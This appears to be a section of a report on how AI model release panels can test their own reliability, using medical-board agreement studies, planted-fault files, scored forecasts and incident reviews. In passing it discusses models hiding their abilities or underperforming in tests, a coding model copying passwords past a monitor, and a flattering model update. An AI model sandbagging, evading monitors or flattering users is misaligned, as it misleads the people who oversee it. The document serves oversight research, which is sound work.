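kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

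A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the two panels agree on 88% of models and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each panel approved half of the models, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 88% would give a kappa of 0.76. By convention, researchers usually call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

The review *Diagnosing interstitial lung disease by multidisciplinary discussion* describes the best-known use of kappa to compare medical panels, a study of lung disease by Walsh and colleagues. Seven teams, each with at least a clinician, a radiologist and a pathologist, diagnosed the same 70 patients. Kappa for their first-choice diagnoses was 0.50. The teams also stated how likely they thought each diagnosis was, and the researchers compared these likelihoods using a weighted kappa, which counts near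 agreement as partial agreement.

| Diagnosis | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (scarring without a known cause) | 0.71 |
| Lung disease linked to connective tissue disease | 0.72 |
| Non-specific interstitial pneumonia | 0.42 |
| Hypersensitivity pneumonitis (a reaction to inhaled substances) | 0.29 |

The review attributes part of the disagreement to diseases having overlapping features and part to differences in how the teams work. A release panel could similarly be consistent about cyberattacks, where the model being tested either breaks into a system or doesn't, and inconsistent about whether a model is hiding its abilities. The panel should therefore measure agreement separately for each type of harm.

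### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Two panels can agree because they share an error. To check accuracy, researchers need to compare the panels' decisions with something outside the panels, such as what later happened to the patient. Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is usually deadlier than the diseases it resembles, so if doctors diagnose it correctly, patients with that diagnosis should die sooner than patients diagnosed with the similar diseases.

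*Diagnostic accuracy of a clinical diagnosis of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* reports both agreement and this kind of accuracy. Experts agreed with one another more (weighted kappa 0.65) than doctors at university hospitals did (0.56). The measure of accuracy was the C-index, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly predicting which patients die sooner. The experts scored 0.74 and university doctors with more than 20 years of experience scored 0.72, but the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that a group can agree more without being much more accurate, although the comparison is imperfect because the agreement figure covers university doctors of all levels of experience.

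When outcomes are unavailable, researchers sometimes write an answer key and compare the panel's decisions with it. *A prospective study comparing highly qualified Molecular Tumor Boards with AI-powered software* (Bando, Naito and colleagues, 2024) describes a Japanese test with 50 mock patients. Leading doctors from the country's main cancer genetics hospitals agreed on the ideal treatment for each patient, based on the tumor's mutations. The hospitals' boards matched these answers 62% of the time, with individual hospitals ranging from 48% to 86%. An AI system called QA Commons matched them 84% of the time.

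The boards matched the answer key for 88% to 100% of mutations when the evidence was strong, but for only 18% to 30% when it was weak. Weak evidence also makes the key less trustworthy, because it is the consensus of a few doctors, who may be wrong. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes QA Commons. A release panel needs a more reliable answer key than expert opinion, and deliberately inserted faults can provide one.

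### Scoring meetings with MDT-MODe

An observer can also look for weaknesses in the meeting without knowing the right decision. With MDT-MODe, which researchers used in the London fatigue study, the observer scores 12 items for every patient on a scale from 1 to 5, whose points are defined by written descriptions of behavior. Six items cover the information presented, and the other six cover the contributions of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists, specialist nurses and the chair.

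The six information items could be adapted for a release panel as follows, though nobody has validated this version.

| MDT-MODe item | Possible item for a release panel |
|---|---|
| Case history | How the developer trained the model, and incidents with earlier versions |
| Scans | Test results, with raw logs |
| Pathology | Tests by outside evaluators |
| Other illnesses | Weaknesses in the systems the model will connect to |
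| Psychological and social circumstances | The teams, tasks and supervision involved |
| Patient's views | Views of the people who would bear the harm |

Scores are useful only if different observers give similar ones. Soukup and colleagues, who studied 822 filmed discussions, had each new rater read about the scale and practice on videos until the rater's scores reached a reliability of at least 0.70 against an expert's, where 1 is perfect agreement. Second raters then scored 15% to 20% of the discussions without seeing the first scores. The expert was also the study's main rater, so the training shows that other people could learn to score as the expert did, but not that the expert's scores were right.

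Adding up the scores can hide a serious gap. A file that scores 5 on five items and 1 on outside tests gets 26 out of 30, the same total as a file with two 5s and four 4s. A release panel should look at each item separately and investigate any score of 1 or 2.

A panel can get a perfect MDT-MODe score and still make a bad decision, because its members can all contribute fully and draw the wrong conclusion. In the ovarian cancer study described earlier, scores did not correlate with overall survival. The scale is best used to find faults that a panel can fix before its next meeting, such as logs that nobody opened.

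### Whether feedback and training improve teams

Hospitals have several tools for giving boards feedback. Guilabert, Prades and colleagues (2022), in *A Web-Based Self-assessment Model for Evaluating Multidisciplinary Cancer Teams in Spain*, tested one with 243 professionals from 15 boards. Each member spent 12 to 14 minutes rating the board on quality criteria. The team then spent about 45 minutes discussing the results and writing an improvement plan. The tool flags a criterion for discussion when fewer than 60% of members choose the same rating. This could reveal that a chair and a junior member have very different views of the same meeting.

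Members rated their satisfaction with the tool 7.6 out of 10, but the pilot did not test whether boards improved afterwards. Schweiger and colleagues report that evaluation tools have improved how teams function, which is worthwhile but isn't the same as improving their decisions.

The evidence for training is stronger. Chinese researchers ran a randomized trial in which 24 heart teams judged 480 old cases. Two teams from each arm judged every case independently. Before starting, the teams in one arm reviewed the latest evidence together and held a practice meeting. These teams also had two surgeons and two cardiologists who insert stents, while the ordinary teams had one of each, plus a general cardiologist.

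| | Trained teams | Ordinary teams |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams agreed on the treatment | 72.1% | 65.8% |
| Kappa between teams | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Decisions that guidelines support weakly or advise against | 19.4% | 33.0% |

The trial cannot separate the effect of training from that of the different membership. A team that has just reviewed the evidence will also tend to do better when researchers judge its decisions against guidelines based on that evidence. Because the cases were old, nobody could tell whether patients would have done better.

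Japan has tried training its cancer genetics boards. The boards' recommendations for treatments still in research varied, so National Cancer Center Japan and the Japanese Society of Medical Oncology developed a program to share information about those treatments (National Cancer Center Japan, 2023). The researchers tested the boards on simulated cases before and after the program and concluded that it had significantly improved the boards' recommendations, according to Physician's Weekly. However, the test measured agreement with a central committee, so boards could score higher by learning the committee's preferences.

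A release panel could hold a practice meeting on an old file with little effort. Members could learn the procedure, and discover that they define "severe harm" differently, before a real launch depends on them.

### Why release panels learn slowly

Release panels make far fewer decisions than tumor boards and get less feedback on them. Severe harm is also likely to be rare, even if some decisions are bad.

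Suppose a panel approves ten models a year for three years and none causes severe harm. If the true risk were 10% per model, the chance of 30 releases without severe harm would be about 4% (0.9³⁰). The panel can therefore be fairly confident that the average risk of the models it approves is below 10%, but little more. To show with the same confidence that the risk is below 2%, the threshold in the earlier example, it would need about 150 releases in a row without severe harm. That would take 15 years, and results from the first models would be weak evidence about the last.

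Harm may also come late. Someone could copy an open-weight model today and misuse it in two years, when better tools are available.

A panel that wrongly blocks a safe model will probably never find out, because nobody sees what the model would have done. If another company releases a similar model, the results offer a clue, though that company may have different safeguards and customers. A panel that learns only from visible incidents could become too cautious without ever seeing evidence of its mistakes.

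Release panels therefore need other ways to test themselves. Four are practical now.

### Duplicate panels

The most direct method is to give the same file to two panels that don't communicate. The coding model's file took ten hours of meetings, so a second panel of seven would spend another 70 person-hours on it. A developer might do this for one or two important releases a year and use the heart team method for the rest, giving old files to new members who don't know the original decision. Removing the model's name from the file would help, although experts may still recognize the model.

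Comparing only the final decisions would tell us little. If two panels agreed on eight of ten releases, their true agreement rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The panels should also compare their judgments on each claim. The coding model has 40 claims, so one file gives 40 comparisons, though these are not fully independent because one misunderstanding can affect many claims.

When the panels disagree about a live release, they can follow the earlier procedure for an outlying estimate. They first look at each other's evidence, then pause for a test if one could settle the question.

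### Files with planted faults

A planted-fault test supplies the answer key that real releases lack. Someone outside the panel takes an old or invented case file and inserts a known fault, and the panel reviews the file as usual. For the coding model, the person could:

- change the summary so that it reports two failures when the logs contain nine
- state that the monitor covers a folder it doesn't scan
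- remove the note that one test ended early
- put the facts about temporary files, the nightly backup and the outside contractor in three separate appendices

The panel should report its results separately for each type of fault, because the last tests whether members combine facts, while the first only tests whether somebody opened the logs.

If a panel catches 14 of 20 planted faults, its catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. The panel might therefore miss anywhere from about one in eight such faults to more than half. Planting more faults would narrow the range.

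| Planted faults | Caught | 95% confidence interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 46–88% |
| 40 | 28 | 53–83% |
| 80 | 56 | 59–80% |
| 320 | 224 | 65–75% |

About 80 faults are enough to estimate the panel's catch rate to within roughly ten percentage points. If a new procedure raises the rate from 70% to 85%, an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires about 120 faults before the change and another 120 after it. Even 20 faults can reveal a very weak panel, since a panel that catches only four of them probably has a true catch rate below 50%.

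A single panel is unlikely to review 80 test files. It could put several faults in each file, but readers who find the first will search harder for the next, and a reader who skips the logs will miss every fault in them. Developers could instead share a library of test files and pool their results, which would measure the average panel's catch rate. Each panel could also test its readers individually, without holding meetings. An AI reviewer can read hundreds of test files in a day, so its catch rate is much easier to measure than a human panel's.

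The test also needs files without planted faults, because a panel that objects to everything would catch all 20. If the panel objects to one of these files, someone should check the objection before counting it as a false alarm, since the original developer may have left a real fault there.

Planted faults differ from real ones in ways that can make a panel look better than it is. Testers can plant only faults they have thought of, so the test can't cover dangers that nobody has imagined. A planted fault also has to leave some trace in the file, whereas a model that deliberately underperforms in tests may leave none. Members who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, especially if half of the test files contain faults and only one real file in 20 does. An unusually subtle planted fault could instead make a good panel look weak.

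Faults taken from past incidents are more realistic because at least one real team missed them. Members must not recognize the incident, so the organizer may need to change the product and the names. The organizer should never plant a fault in a file for a live release. If the panel missed it, the false information could influence the decision, and members who discovered it might stop trusting the files.

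These tests would also help judge outside reviewers. For example, nobody knows what share of the problems in DeepMind's safety case its six reviewers found.

### Forecasts that someone scores later

Panel members already estimate the probability of severe harm, but severe harm is too rare to show whose estimates are good. If one member says 1% and another says 8%, and no severe harm occurs, both look right. Members should also forecast more likely events whose outcomes will be known within weeks or months, such as whether the monitor will miss a password during the 90-day trial.

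The Brier score is a simple way to grade these forecasts. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the security specialist gives a 60% chance that the monitor will miss a password, and a colleague gives 10%. If the monitor misses one, the specialist scores 0.16 (0.4²) and the colleague 0.81 (0.9²). If it doesn't, they score 0.36 and 0.01.

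The Brier score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the probability is 60% can expect to average 0.24 by saying so and a worse 0.33 by saying 90%. This discourages members from exaggerating to move the panel's average in the direction they favor, although a member with a large bonus tied to the launch may not care about a Brier score.

A single forecast is very weak evidence of a member's skill, because the better forecaster will often score worse by chance. With eight questions for each of ten releases, every member would have 80 scored forecasts after a year. That is enough to identify someone who regularly gives a 90% chance to events that happen half the time, but not to rank members precisely. A member who forecasts monitor failures well may still know little about biological weapons.

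Panel members should forecast some results that engineers can check even if the panel holds the model back. For example, they could forecast whether the model will copy a password more than five times in the next 100 test runs. The panel would then get some feedback on a decision to hold a model back, which otherwise provides none.

### Reviewing incidents after release

When a released model causes harm, the panel should go back to its records and find where the warning was lost.

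| What the record shows | What to change |
|---|---|
| The evidence existed, but the file omitted it | The checklist, and the developer's duty to disclose |
| The file contained it, but no reader noticed | The choice of readers and how they divide the logs |
| A reader noticed, but the panel dismissed the concern | The rule for lone alarms |
| The panel understood the risk and accepted it | Possibly nothing, if the estimate was reasonable |
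| The developer changed the model or broke a condition | The expiry rules and checks on conditions |

This works only if the record is complete. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, belongs in the third row because some testers had voiced doubts before its release. Without a record of those doubts, a reviewer might have concluded that nobody had noticed a problem.

People who know about an accident tend to think the warning signs were obvious. To reduce this bias, the coordinator can mix the original file with files for similar models that caused no trouble, then give them all to new readers who don't know about the accident. If most of them find the fault without raising many false alarms about the other files, the first panel probably should have found it too. If they raise equally serious concerns about every file, the warning signs were much less clear than they now seem.

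Severe incidents will be rare, so the panel should also review near misses, such as a monitor stopping the coding model just before it sends a password outside the company. It should also examine a few randomly chosen releases that went well, because the panel may have approved a safe model for a bad reason and could later approve a dangerous one for the same reason.
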